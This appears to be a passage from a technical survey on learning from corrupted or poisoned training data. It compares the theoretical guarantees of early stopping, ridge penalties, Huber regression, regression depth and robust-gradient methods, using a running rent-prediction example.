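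The proof assumes that ĝₜ is correct on average given the current weights, which holds if example t is fresh and played no part in earlier attacks. An attacker who sees the whole sample can violate this assumption by making wₜ depend on examples still to come. The argument still holds on the clean sample if the algorithm draws its examples at random, with replacement, from the poisoned set. The uniform bound of Amir and colleagues then extends it to fresh data, adding a term of order GD/√n.

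In another respect the reduction to gradients is too pessimistic. A false record stays the same throughout training, so all its gradients come from one loss function, whereas an arbitrary ζₜ can point in a new direction at every step. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) finds that when many machines train a model together, those that send arbitrary gradients hurt generalisation more than those that hold poisoned data.

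### When D is the distance from the start

In this theorem, D is the radius of the whole permitted set, and the starting point w0 may lie anywhere inside it. A good starting point therefore does not improve the bound as stated.

The remedy is to centre the permitted set on w0. If the set is a ball of radius D around w0 that contains w*, the initial squared distance to w* is at most D² instead of 4D², and the sampling term falls to D(G + B)/√T. The corruption term keeps its factor of 2D because the attack may push wₜ to the opposite side of w0 from w*.

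Without a permitted set, the error bound still depends on the distance from the start to the solution, but the attack adds to that distance. *Convergence Rates of Inexact Proximal-Gradient Methods for Convex Optimization* (2011) analyses gradient methods for smooth convex losses when every gradient may contain an error. The usual 1/k rate after k steps survives if the errors have a finite sum, and convergence requires their running total to stay within order √k. *Optimal Computational Trade-Off of Inexact Proximal Methods* (2012) restates the bound for errors in the part of each step that handles a penalty or constraint. The bound is proportional to (‖x₀ − x*‖ + accumulated errors)²/k, where x₀ is the start and x* the solution, as if the errors had moved the start further away. When a fixed fraction of the data is corrupted, the accumulated errors grow in proportion to k, so the bound also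 grows with k. Training needs a permitted set, a penalty or an early stop to limit the distance.

### A linear model on poisoned digits

Wang and colleagues tested their bound on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They trained a linear model on the clean images and compared it with linear models trained on 500 to 60,000 poisoned ones. The attack changed the images but not their labels. According to their conference poster, the attack's total budget was C√n, so the corruption level C, which ranged from 50 to 500, is not a count of altered images.

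The excess loss and the excess classification error both fell as n grew and rose with C, as the bound predicts. The curves also seemed to change near C = 250, which is close to √n for the full 60,000 images. Wang and colleagues say their bound stops being informative at this level, where the average shift is about one unit per image.

The agreement with √n is weaker evidence than the general trend because it depends on the pixel units. Multiplying every pixel value by ten would make the same attack ten times larger in C but leave √n unchanged.

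### A distance penalty in a very wide network

Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, put a centred penalty on neural networks whose training labels contain random errors. A neural network is not linear in its weights θ. But a very wide one moves its weights so little during training that its output is close to

f(θ₀, x) + φ(x)·(θ − θ₀),

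where θ₀ is the random starting point and φ(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at θ₀. If the initial output is near zero, this is a linear model with features φ(x), and the earlier results for linear models apply.

Hu and colleagues minimise half the sum of squared errors plus (λ²/2)‖θ − θ₀‖². Dividing by n shows that this is the centred ridge penalty with strength λ²/n. For a sufficiently wide network, gradient descent on this objective converges to kernel ridge regression, which is ridge regression written in terms of similarities between examples:

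f(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λ²I)⁻¹ỹ.

The matrix K holds the products φ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ) for all pairs of training examples, k(x) holds the products φ(x)·φ(xᵢ) for each training example, and ỹ lists the noisy labels.

Their Theorem 5.1 assumes true labels y between −1 and 1, plus independent noise that averages to zero at every input and has scale σ. The diagonal entries of K must add up to at most order n. The loss must be zero for a correct prediction, lie between 0 and 1, and change no faster than the prediction. With high probability, the expected clean loss is then at most

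((λ + O(1))/2)·√(yᵀK⁻¹y/n) + O(σ/λ) + Δ,

where Δ vanishes as n grows. The left-hand side is the whole clean loss, which is at least as large as the excess risk.

The quantity D_y = √(yᵀK⁻¹y) is the length of the shortest move from the starting point that fits every clean label exactly. Let Z be the matrix with columns φ(xᵢ), so that K = ZᵀZ. The shortest v with φ(xᵢ)·v = yᵢ for all i is v = ZK⁻¹y, and its squared length is yᵀK⁻¹ZᵀZK⁻¹y = yᵀK⁻¹y. D_y depends only on the clean labels, so noise does not increase it.

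Increasing the penalty λ now has opposite effects on two terms of the bound. The distance term, λD_y/(2√n), grows because the network falls further short of the clean labels, while the noise term, of order σ/λ, shrinks because the network fits less of the noise. In the proof, the constant in the noise term is 5/2 when the average diagonal entry of K is one. With σ = D_y = 1 and n = 10,000, the sum of the two terms is smallest near λ = 22, where it is about 0.22. The noise term alone is 0.5 at λ = 5, and the distance term alone is 0.5 at λ = 100.

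With the best λ, this sum shrinks as n^(−1/4), more slowly than the D_y/√n that Hu and colleagues give for clean labels. It still shrinks to zero, provided D_y grows more slowly than √n. This result requires noise that averages to zero at every input, and an adversary has no reason to choose such noise. Random flips in a two-class problem satisfy the condition after a small change. If each label flips with probability p, the average noisy label is (1 − 2p)y, which still has the correct sign. The noise part of the bound then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2p), which is five at p = 0.4.

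Hu and colleagues also trained a standard 34-layer image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The table gives its test accuracy on clean images after training with the usual cross-entropy loss.

| Wrong training labels | Early stopping | Auxiliary variables, final epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.05% | 94.22% |
| 20% | 89.73% | 92.07% |
| 40% | 86.35% | 87.81% |
| 60% | 79.13% | 82.60% |

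These figures come from a variant of the method that gives each training example its own trainable number bᵢ to absorb error in the label. It fits the label with f(θ, xᵢ) + λbᵢ and discards the bᵢ after training. In a very wide network, this variant follows exactly the same path as the distance penalty. Hu and colleagues think the 34-layer network was probably not in that regime, so the table doesn't directly test the distance penalty. They tested the penalty itself on two easier tasks, telling fives from eights and aeroplanes from cars. It did about as well as early stopping, and better than training without either.

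### Wide networks can stay close and still be vulnerable

Wang and colleagues' theorems for two-layer networks put an upper limit on the width m, even though the weights of wider networks move less during training. The theorems assume that a linear rule in the features of an infinitely wide network separates the classes with margin γ. If an attack shifts the inputs by a total of S, m must lie between 1/γ⁸ and n/(γ⁴S²), up to logarithmic factors. The misclassification rate, averaged over the training steps, is then of order 1/(γ²√n). Such a width exists only if S is at most of order γ²√n, the same √n condition as in the linear case.

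The upper limit arises because the bound on the change in loss from a shift δ grows as √(md)‖δ‖. If every shift is shorter than about 1/√(md), their total can grow in proportion to n, and the error rate improves to order 1/(γ²n). A third theorem, for random label flips, allows roughly √n of them and also limits the width.

In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with widths from 10 to 100,000, networks trained on clean data became more accurate as they grew wider. With poisoned data, accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell. Wang and colleagues point out that their theory does not prove that width causes the fall, because the upper limit on width in their sufficient condition may be an artefact of the proof. But the experiments are a reason not to judge safety by the distance in weights alone. In the convex bound, the harm is a distance multiplied by a change in gradient, and a design that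 shrinks the distance may enlarge the change.

### Early stopping as an implicit limit on distance

The simplest way to stay near w0 is to stop early. If no gradient has norm greater than G, T steps of size η move the weights at most ηTG. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, show why those first steps tend to fit the correct labels more than the false ones.

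Suppose the inputs form K tight clusters of similar size, and all examples in a cluster have the same true label. Someone then mislabels up to a fixed share of each cluster, which can be as high as a quarter when the classes are +1 and −1. If gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer runs for the right number of steps, at most of order K, the network predicts the true label for every input near a cluster centre, including the mislabelled training examples. When the clusters are tight and clearly distinct, the weights have by then moved a distance of order √K.

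The true labels in a cluster all push the weights in the same direction, so the network learns them quickly. To fit a false label as well, the network must give very different outputs for almost identical inputs. Li and colleagues prove that this requires the weights to move from their starting point by a distance of at least order (difference in labels)/(difference in inputs). Likewise, the rent model needs a slope of 1,000 to fit two flats exactly when their floor areas differ by 0.01 and their recorded rents differ by 10.

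Li and colleagues replaced half the MNIST training labels with random ones, and the early-stopped network still agreed with the true labels on nearly all the training images. In a smaller experiment, networks trained on more false labels ended up further from their initial weights. Li and colleagues also suggest penalising that distance directly.

Their theorem lets an adversary choose which labels to change, but only up to the permitted share of each cluster. Mislabelling one whole cluster takes n/K records, or 2% of the data if K = 50. Those false labels are consistent with one another, and gradient descent learns them as readily as true ones. Limiting the distance from the starting point can also fail to protect the model when the data contain leverage points. For a flat recorded with a floor area of 100 standard deviations, a slope change of 0.1 can fit a label error of 10.

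### Stopping compared with a penalty

For least squares, stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect as a ridge penalty. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) studies gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. For any input matrix, the estimation risk of gradient flow at time t is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with λ = 1/t.

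The comparison extends to other convex losses and to corrupted data. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) links training steps to explicit penalties through deterministic inequalities. One inequality of this type follows from tracking squared distances, as in the proof above. If the training loss L is convex and smooth and η is small enough, gradient descent on the full data satisfies, for every w,

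L(w_T) + ‖w_T − w‖²/(2ηT) ≤ L(w) + ‖w0 − w‖²/(2ηT).

A centred ridge fit satisfies the same inequality with λ in place of 1/(ηT). Now set w = w* and recall that corruption changes the loss gap between two points by at most 2εG times their distance. On the clean sample, the early-stopped weights are then worse than w* by at most

D²/(2ηT) + 2ε²G²ηT.

This bound is smallest at ηT = D/(2εG), where it equals 2εGD. That matches the sharper bound for a penalised convex fit, so stopping at the best time gives the same guarantee as a well-tuned penalty. With ε = 1% and G = D = 1, the best stopping point is ηT = 50.

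Finer comparisons of ridge penalties and early stopping reach opposite conclusions about which is better. In a high-dimensional linear model, *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) finds that an optimal ridge penalty can be nearly efficient statistically, while optimal early stopping cannot. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (2025) concludes instead that implicit regularisation (early stopping) dominates explicit regularisation (ridge). A guarantee up to a constant factor, such as 1.69, is compatible with either method being better in a particular problem.

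Logistic regression with more features than examples needs some limit on training. The model can classify every training example correctly, including those with noisy labels, and gradient descent then keeps increasing the size of the weights. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove that the clean logistic risk then grows without limit, whereas the excess risk tends to zero with the best stopping time. Their labels contain ordinary noise from a logistic model, not deliberate corruption, and the best stopping time depends on the unknown w*. They also compare the full paths of gradient descent and ridge solutions for smooth convex losses. At matched settings, the ratio of the two solutions' distances from the start is between 0.585 and 3.415, and their directions differ by at most 45 degrees.

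Stopping early does not always help, even when many labels are random. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, solve a case exactly. A share ρ of the training labels are coin flips and the rest follow a linear rule. The model is a kernel method whose kernel has a linear part of strength μ₁², which learns the rule, and a non-linear remainder of strength μ₂², which allows it to memorise the exceptions. Without a penalty, an early stop lowers the final classification error exactly when

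μ₁ > μ₂/√(π/(2(1 − ρ)²) − 1).

For early stopping to reduce error, μ₁ must exceed about 1.03μ₂ when 10% of labels are random, but only about 0.44μ₂ when 50% are. This threshold does not depend on the number of examples per feature. Below it, the kernel reaches its lowest error by training until every label fits. Above it, a tuned ridge penalty does strictly better than the best stopping time. The gain from stopping can be small. For one kernel that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová examine in detail, it is mostly a few tenths of a percentage point.

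They also trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled photographs of cats and dogs and 1,400 photographs of cars with random cat or dog labels. Smaller networks became worse at telling cats from dogs late in training. The larger, deeper ones reached their best accuracy only after they had fitted all the random labels, and then lost little of it. The exact theory does not explain this result for the larger networks. The experiment also does not cover an adversary, whose false labels would pull the model in a common direction, unlike random labels.

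### When the good model is far away

Every form of restraint in this section makes a good model hard to reach if it lies far from the start. In Li and colleagues' setting, the necessary distance grows as √K, so the model must move further when the data are more varied. Up to logarithmic factors, Wu and colleagues' bound has two parts. The first has the familiar form GD/√n and covers the portion of w* that training aims to reach. The second accounts for the predictions lost by leaving out the rest of w*.

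How much early stopping leaves unlearned depends on the variance of the inputs as well as on how far the weights must move. Under gradient flow on half the squared loss, the gap between an uncorrelated feature's weight and its target shrinks as e^(−st), where s is the feature's variance. Suppose a feature has variance 0.01 and its weight should move by 10. Stopping at t = 50 leaves 61% of that gap and an excess risk of 0.37, even on clean data. A feature with variance 1 whose weight should move by 1 matters just as much for the predictions, but gradient flow learns it almost completely by t = 5.

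The excess risk from the low-variance feature does not fall to 0.01 until about t = 230. For a loss with bounded gradients, training 4.6 times as long also multiplies the corruption term 2ε²G²ηT by 4.6.

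## When only the labels are corrupted, can a robust loss match the clean rate?

When only the labels are corrupted, a well-chosen training loss limits the excess squared risk that false labels add to order σ²ε², which does not depend on D.

### A cap on the pull, and curvature to resist it

The Huber loss with threshold γ equals r²/2 when the miss r lies between −γ and γ, and γ|r| − γ²/2 otherwise. Its derivative with respect to r is r, capped at −γ and γ, so whatever a record's label, its contribution to the gradient is at most γ times the length of its input. In the earlier ridge example, one false rent of 125,000 moved the fitted slope by 10. With γ = σ = 1 and no penalty, the same record moves the slope fitted with the Huber loss by at most about 0.0003, and a larger false rent would move it no further.

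The cap limits the gradient error to order ε, and curvature then limits the excess risk to order ε², as with the curved losses discussed earlier. If the clean loss has curvature μ near w* and the false labels add a slope g, the minimum moves by g/μ and the excess risk is g²/(2μ).

d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, state a general version. If a convex training loss has curvature of at least μ within a radius R of w*, and its gradient at w* has length g below μR/2, then the minimiser lies within 2g/μ of w*. The loss needs to be curved only near w*, which suits the Huber loss because it is straight further out. For features of variance one, its curvature at w* is the share of labels whose noise lies within γ. For Gaussian noise and γ = σ, that share is 68%.

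The earlier bound, 2ε²G²/μ, is looser because G includes the length of the input. That factor is unnecessary when the inputs are genuine. If a Gaussian input has variance one in every direction, its component along any one direction has an average absolute value of only 0.8, and an adversary who cannot alter the inputs cannot make them point the same way.

The table gives the added excess squared risk in large samples for the earlier single-feature example, in which a falsifier changes 1% of the rents by 10, upwards for large flats and downwards for small ones. The Huber loss uses γ = 1.

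| Flats with false rents | Least squares | Huber loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.0064 | 0.00014 |
| The most extreme floor areas | 0.084 | 0.0021 |

Changing the rents by 1,000 instead of 10 would multiply the least-squares figures by 10,000 and leave the Huber figures as they are.

### Chinot's theorem

Chinot (2019), in *ERM and RERM are optimal estimators for regression problems*, proves a bound of this kind for many models. The bound covers any method that minimises the average training loss, with or without a norm penalty. The inputs are independent draws from the clean distribution. A set O of at most half the records has false labels. The values of these labels may depend on everything, but the choice of records in O cannot depend on the inputs.

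The set of permitted predictors must be convex. The loss must also be convex, and its slope with respect to the prediction must be at most L. Unlike G, L does not include the length of the input, so L = γ for the Huber loss.

The remaining assumption is the local Bernstein condition. Let f* be the best permitted predictor and write ‖f − f*‖ for the prediction error of f. The condition is that

‖f − f*‖² ≤ A · (excess risk of f)

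for every permitted f whose prediction error equals r, where r is the error the theorem is going to guarantee. The excess risk here is measured in the training loss. A is large when the clean loss is flat, and for a quadratic loss with curvature μ it is 2/μ. The condition is local because it places no demand on predictors further away than r.

The theorem then gives, with high probability and up to constant factors,

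prediction error ≤ rₙ + A·L·|O|/n,

where rₙ is the method's clean error rate (including a small term for the confidence level) and |O|/n is the corrupted fraction ε. The excess risk in the training loss is at most of order r²/A.

The proof uses a sphere of radius r around f*. If some predictor outside the sphere had a training loss as low as that of f*, then by convexity some predictor on the sphere would too. To rule this out, it is enough to show that every predictor on the sphere has a higher training loss than f*.

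On the sphere of radius r around the best predictor f*, the genuine labels make a predictor f look worse than f* by about r²/A, less sampling error. The false labels can make f look better by at most L times the sum of |f(xᵢ) − f*(xᵢ)| over the corrupted records, divided by n. Because the inputs of those records are genuine, this bound is about Lεr, again up to sampling error. The disadvantage from the genuine labels grows as r² and the bound only as r, so the disadvantage is larger once r exceeds ALε plus the clean rate. The argument does not depend on the starting point, because the sphere is centred on f*.

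For a linear model with d uncorrelated Gaussian features, the sampling error on the sphere is of order Lr√(d/n). Setting it equal to r²/A gives rₙ = AL√(d/n).

A can still depend on the distance D. In the earlier coin-flip example, the absolute loss was linear between the two candidate weights. With ε = 1%, the weight 0 has a prediction error of 1 and an excess risk of about 0.01, so A must be at least about 100. ALε is then about 1, the same as D.

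### Linear, sparse and kernel models

For Huber regression, Chinot takes A = 4/α, where α is a lower bound on the probability that a genuine label falls within γ of any prediction close to the best one. With Gaussian noise and γ proportional to σ, α is a constant and the prediction error is of order

σ(√(d/n) + ε).

The noise does not need a finite variance. For standard Cauchy noise, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, α = 1/4 and γ ≈ 0.83 satisfy the condition when d/n and ε are small enough. Squared risk is infinite here, but prediction error is still well defined.

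A second application is a sparse model, where only s of the d weights are nonzero. Adding an ℓ1 penalty (λ times the sum of the absolute weights) to the Huber loss gives an error of order σ(√(s log d/n) + ε) when the features are uncorrelated. With 10,000 records and 10,000 features, ten of which matter, the clean part of this error is about 0.1σ, similar to that of the 100-feature model without a penalty. But once more than about √(sn log d) labels are false, the λ in Chinot's theorem depends on both s and the number of false labels, which are usually unknown.

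The third case is kernel regression with the Huber loss and a penalty on the norm of the fitted function. The clean rate depends on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues fall. If the k-th eigenvalue falls as 1/k², the clean error is of order n^(−1/3), or roughly 0.05 with 10,000 records, and the false labels again add a term linear in ε.

### What replaces D

In the linear bound, the effect of false labels depends on γ/α, which is proportional to σ when γ is proportional to σ. Choosing γ involves a trade-off. A direct large-sample calculation gives the following figures for worst-case false labels, assuming Gaussian noise, Gaussian inputs and a small share of false labels at random positions.

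| Threshold | Prediction error from false labels | Clean excess risk relative to least squares |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 3σ | 2.4εσ | 1.00 |
| γ = σ | 1.2εσ | 1.11 |
| γ near 0 (absolute loss) | 1.0εσ | 1.57 |

An office that greatly overestimates σ therefore gets less protection against corrupted labels, while one that underestimates it does worse on clean data. Neither error makes the result depend on last year's weights.

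A ridge penalty centred at w0 adds excess risk that grows with D, even with no false labels. At w*, the penalty pulls the estimate towards w0 with force λD, and only the curvature of the loss resists it. With γ = σ = 1 and λ = 0.1, this adds about 0.016 to the excess squared risk if D = 1 and about 0.068 if D = 2. The penalty also adds curvature, which slightly reduces the effect of false labels, but the error they cause is only 1.2εσ, so there is little to gain.

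The norm of f* also matters in Chinot's kernel example. The penalty lets the fit move away from f* by a distance proportional to that norm, and the noise condition has to hold for predictions that far from f*. The threshold γ must exceed a multiple of the norm (which is D when w0 = 0), and the corruption term grows with γ. Chinot simplifies the example by assuming the norm is at most one.

### How many false labels are harmless?

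False labels do not change the order of the error as long as σε is below σ√(d/n). The noise level σ cancels, so the condition is that ε is below √(d/n), or equivalently that there are fewer than √(dn) false labels. The table takes d = 100 and σ = 1 and sets all constants to one.

| | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean excess risk, σ²d/n | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Tolerated share of false labels, √(d/n) | 10% | 1% |
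| Tolerated number of false labels, √(dn) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Risk added by 1% false labels, σ²ε² | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

With a hundred times as many lettings, the office can tolerate ten times as many false rents, but they must make up a tenth of the previous share. The tolerable share falls because more data reduces the clean error but doesn't change the effect of a fixed share of false labels. At 1% corruption, the false labels add little to the excess risk with 10,000 lettings, but with 100 million they would add a hundred times the clean excess risk.

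Both counts are √d = 10 times the 100 and 1,000 false records at which corruption began to matter in the general bound for Lipschitz losses.

Corruption is "harmless" here if it leaves the order of the error unchanged, even if the error itself grows. With 10,000 lettings, γ = σ and 10% false labels at random positions, the large-sample calculation gives an added risk of about 0.017, on top of a clean Huber risk of about 0.011.

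Chinot's theorem does not settle such cases because it leaves a constant unspecified. For Huber regression, it requires γ to be more than 18 times the error it guarantees. With 10,000 lettings, that error is already 0.1γ/α times the unspecified constant, so the requirement fails unless the constant is well below one.

### Sparse models and the older √ε bound

The sparse case has a separate history. Dalalyan and Thompson (2019), in *Outlier-robust estimation of a sparse linear model using ℓ1-penalized Huber's M-estimator*, had already proved a bound linear in ε for Gaussian inputs and Gaussian noise. Their error is of order

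σ√(s log d/n) + σε log n

when the covariance of the inputs is well enough behaved on sparse directions. Without the logarithms, about √(sn) false labels leave the clean rate intact.

They start from a method that looks different from Huber regression. Every record gets its own correction t to its label, at a price of γ|t|. For a miss r, the best correction minimises (r − t)²/2 + γ|t|. If |r| is at most γ, the best t is zero and the cost is r²/2. Otherwise the best t shrinks the miss to γ, and the cost is γ|r| − γ²/2. These are the two pieces of the Huber loss, so fitting the corrections and the weights together is the same as Huber regression. (A squared price on t would only rescale the squared loss and would cap nothing.)

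The best earlier bound for this method, by Nguyen and Tran, had σ√ε in place of σε. At 1% corruption and σ = 1, the added risk is 0.01 under the earlier bound and 0.0001 under the newer one. Dalalyan and Thompson attribute the gap to the earlier proof rather than the method. That proof bounded the errors in the weights and the corrections together. Each of the εn corrections includes the ordinary noise in its label, so their combined error is of order σ√ε. But those errors affect the weights only to the extent that they correlate with the inputs, and uncorrupted Gaussian inputs correlate only weakly with errors confined to a small set of records.

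Chinot's version removes the factor log n and allows heavy-tailed noise, but it requires the positions of the false labels to be fixed without regard to the inputs. Dalalyan and Thompson's argument holds for all sets of positions at once, so it covers a falsifier who picks out the extreme flats. Such a falsifier can do more damage to Huber regression, as in the first table of this section, where choosing the most extreme flats raised the added risk fifteenfold. Neither theorem is a practical guarantee, and Dalalyan and Thompson describe their own constants as too large to be of any practical relevance.

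### Is the linear term unavoidable?

Chinot extends a lower bound for Huber contamination to false labels and calls the rate minimax because it matches this bound. The argument again uses two models whose data the adversary can make identical, but now by changing only the labels.

For one Gaussian feature and σ = 1, corrupting ε = 1% of the labels can make two slopes 0.031 apart indistinguishable. Any method is therefore off by at least about 0.016 in one of the two cases, an excess risk of about 0.00025, however many lettings the office collects.

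This construction needs more false labels at the extreme floor areas, where the two models differ most. It applies to an adversary who sees the inputs before choosing which labels to change, a case that Chinot's upper bound does not cover.

If exactly 1% of the rents are false at every floor area, flats with extreme floor areas help the learner. The average rent at each floor area is uncertain by about 0.0125, but for a flat three standard deviations above the average floor area, this makes the slope uncertain by only 0.004. With unlimited data, a learner could find the slope exactly by using ever more extreme flats. However, only about one flat in 400 is more than three standard deviations above or below average, and Huber regression does not exploit these flats, so its error stays linear in ε.

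### False labels chosen without seeing the data

The floor disappears when the adversary is oblivious, meaning that it must choose both the positions and the values of the false labels without seeing the inputs. A camera with dead pixels produces errors of this kind, because the fault does not depend on the scene.

The one-feature case shows why this matters. Divide each label by its input, so that each record gives its own estimate of the slope:

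yᵢ/xᵢ = w* + (error in label i)/xᵢ.

The inputs are symmetric around zero and the errors were fixed independently of them, so each error is as likely to push its estimate up as down. The median of the estimates therefore stays near w*, however large the errors are. An adversary who sees the inputs can give each error the same sign as its input, which pushes all the false estimates up and moves the median.

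*Consistent Robust Regression*, by Bhatia, Kamalaruban and colleagues, gave the first efficient method proved to be consistent in this setting, meaning that its error tends to zero as n grows while the corrupted share stays fixed. Each iteration subtracts the current corrections from the labels, fits least squares, and computes how far each original label lies from the fit. It then keeps the k largest gaps as the new corrections and sets the rest to zero, a step called hard thresholding. For Gaussian inputs and noise, the error falls to order σ√(d/n), up to logarithmic factors.

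The theorem covers at most one false label in 20,000, or 50 false rents in a million lettings. False rents begin to affect the order of Huber regression's error only when there are about 10,000 of them. For d = 100, a share of 1/20,000 exceeds √(d/n) only when n is above 40 billion. Bhatia and colleagues chose simple proofs over good constants, and their method withstood much more corruption in their experiments.

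Later work tolerates a much larger share of corrupted labels. *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-Optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues, 2019) chooses the threshold adaptively and uses randomness to escape bad solutions. According to d'Orsi and colleagues, this method works even when the share of good labels shrinks slowly towards zero.

d'Orsi and colleagues show that plain Huber regression does better still. Let α now be the share of labels whose total error is at most 1, with the other errors fixed arbitrarily in advance. For uncorrelated Gaussian inputs and n above a constant times d/α², the excess squared risk is of order d/(α²n), which is optimal up to constants. With 100 features and a million records, d/(α²n) is 0.01 even if 90% of the labels are worthless. An office that knew which 100,000 labels were good could reach about 0.001.

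The false labels now reduce the curvature of the loss instead of adding bias. Their gradients cancel on average, but they lie on the linear part of the loss, so they contribute no curvature. Earlier analyses needed n to grow as d² because they established curvature only within a radius of 1/√d around the true weights, whereas this analysis establishes it within a constant radius. d'Orsi and colleagues also give a faster method that takes medians one feature at a time. It needs an upper limit on the length of the true weights, and its sample size grows with the logarithm of that limit, so some dependence on D returns. *Consistent Estimation for PCA and Sparse Regression with Oblivious Outliers* (2021) adds penalties to the Huber loss to obtain similar results for sparse models.

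These results depend on the symmetry of the inputs or of the errors. A model with an intercept has a feature that always equals 1, so errors that are all positive do not cancel in the intercept estimate. If a clerk adds 1,000 euros to 1% of the rents, chosen without looking at the flats, Huber regression with γ = σ = 1 still estimates the effect of floor area consistently, but its intercept is about 0.015 too high at every sample size.

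The same distinction affects how to read the simulations. Chinot used 1,000 records, 50 features and noise from three distributions, two of them heavy-tailed, and found that the error grew in proportion to the share of false labels. Dalalyan and Thompson also found a linear relationship, using 1,000 records, 100 features and up to 25% false labels. In both experiments the values of the false labels did not depend on the inputs, so neither tests the worst case in the theorems.

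In a time series, each observation is the label for one step and the input for the next, so the distinction between labels and inputs is less clear. In *RobustLDS*, Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026) study a system whose state at each step is a linear function of the previous state plus noise. They call their adversary oblivious too, but only the positions of the false observations are fixed in advance, and the values may depend on the data. Their error bound grows as √ε, like the older bound for sparse regression. They think the bound is probably near-optimal for recovering the system and the corruptions together, but not for recovering the system alone.

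## What changes when the inputs are corrupted as well?

When the inputs are genuine, the Huber loss limits a false label's contribution to the gradient to γ times the norm of the input. An adversary who can also falsify the input can make that norm arbitrarily large, so the contribution no longer has a fixed bound.

### One false floor area

In the rent example with one feature, 10,000 lettings, a true slope of 2 and γ = σ = 1, the adversary replaces one record with a flat whose floor area is 10,000 standard deviations above average and whose rent is 1,000,000. This false record lies on the line of slope 100 through the origin. Until the fitted line passes within 1 of it, it pulls the slope towards 100 with force γ · 10,000/n = 1. The genuine records together pull back with a force of at most about 0.8, because the loss caps the effect of their misses too and their floor areas have an average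 absolute value of 0.8. The fitted slope therefore ends up within 0.0001 of 100, and the excess risk is 98², or about 9,600.

At that slope, the prediction error is less than 1 for the false record and averages 78 for the genuine records. An office that deleted the records with the largest errors would delete genuine ones.

No other convex loss avoids the problem. A convex loss that penalises misses on both sides keeps a minimum slope c for all large misses, so a false record with input x can pull with force c|x|/n. At any target the adversary chooses, the genuine records and the penalty λ‖w − w0‖ pull back with a fixed force, which a large enough x overcomes. A loss that flattens out for large misses would help, because a false record would then add little to the total loss at the true slope. But such a loss is not convex and can have many local minima. Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018),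 in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, note that the classical methods with the strongest guarantees, including those based on non-convex losses, are computationally intractable.

A range check would catch a flat of 10,000 standard deviations, but it works less well with many features. A genuine input with d features of variance one has length about √d. If every false input also has length √d but they all point the same way, each passes a check on length, and together they pull the fit with force εγ√d. With 100 features and 1% corruption, this force is 0.1, which in large samples shifts the Huber fit by 0.15 and adds 0.022 to the excess risk. That is about 150 times the 0.00014 that false labels at random positions can add. With 10,000 features the force is 1, which is more than the genuine records can balance, so the adversary can move the fit anywhere.

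With 100 features, these false inputs double the variance of the inputs in the direction they share. The repairs below are based on detecting changes like this.

### The best possible error stays the same

Gao (2017), in *Robust Regression via Mutivariate Regression Depth*, studies a method that ignores the size of inputs and prediction errors. Each pair of candidate weights w and direction u has a share of records for which (u·x)(y − w·x) is at least zero. The depth of w is the smallest such share over all directions, and the method picks the w with the greatest depth. At the true weights, the product is positive for about half the genuine records and negative for the rest, in every direction. A false record counts as only one record in each share, however extreme its values are.

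With one feature, the deepest slope is the median of the ratios yᵢ/xᵢ. The false flat above adds one ratio of 100, which hardly moves the median. In large samples, 1% Huber contamination can shift this median by at most about 0.016, which matches the floor given earlier for false labels alone.

For Gaussian inputs and noise under Huber contamination, Gao proves an excess squared risk of order

σ² · max(d/n, ε²),

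whatever the covariance of the inputs and however long the true weights are. This is the order that Chinot obtained for false labels alone, so about √(dn) false records are again harmless. As *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) points out, no method is consistent under Huber or strong contamination while the corrupted fraction stays fixed.

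Corrupted inputs therefore do not change the order of the best possible error, but they make it much harder to compute a fit that achieves it. Computing the depth of even one candidate involves every direction in d dimensions, and Adil and colleagues describe the method as taking exponential time.

### Gradient descent with a robust mean

Prasad and colleagues start from the fact that the gradient of the clean risk is a mean, namely the average gradient over clean examples. Good methods already existed for estimating a mean from corrupted data, so they put one inside gradient descent. They apply the idea to generalised linear models as well as to linear regression. Cherapanamjeri, Aras and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Robust Linear Regression in Nearly Linear Time*, give a fast version for the squared loss:

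1. Start at w = 0. To start from w0 instead, first subtract w0·x from every label.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ = (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ of every record.
3. Give each record an importance sᵢ. These add up to one, and none may exceed 1/((1 − 10ε)n), so the procedure can ignore at most a share 10ε of the records. Choose the values that make the second moment of the gradients as small as possible in its worst direction.
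4. Subtract the weighted average gradient from w and return to step 2.

Step 3 works because false records cannot move an average far without also increasing the second moment. To shift the average by m, a share ε of the records must lie m/ε away on average, which adds at least m²/ε to the second moment in that direction. At ε = 1%, a shift of 1 adds 100, which is easy to notice if genuine gradients have a variance near 1, but a shift of 0.1 adds only 1 and can pass as ordinary variation. The remaining gradient error is of order √ε times the spread of the genuine gradients.

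The false flat with rent 1,000,000 has a gradient of −10¹⁰ at w = 0, where the genuine gradients average −2, so step 3 discards it. A false flat of the same size with a rent of zero is harder to detect at first, because its gradient at w = 0 is zero, but it also does no harm there. The algorithm recomputes the gradients in every round, so step 3 discards this flat too once w is near 2, where its gradient is 200 million.

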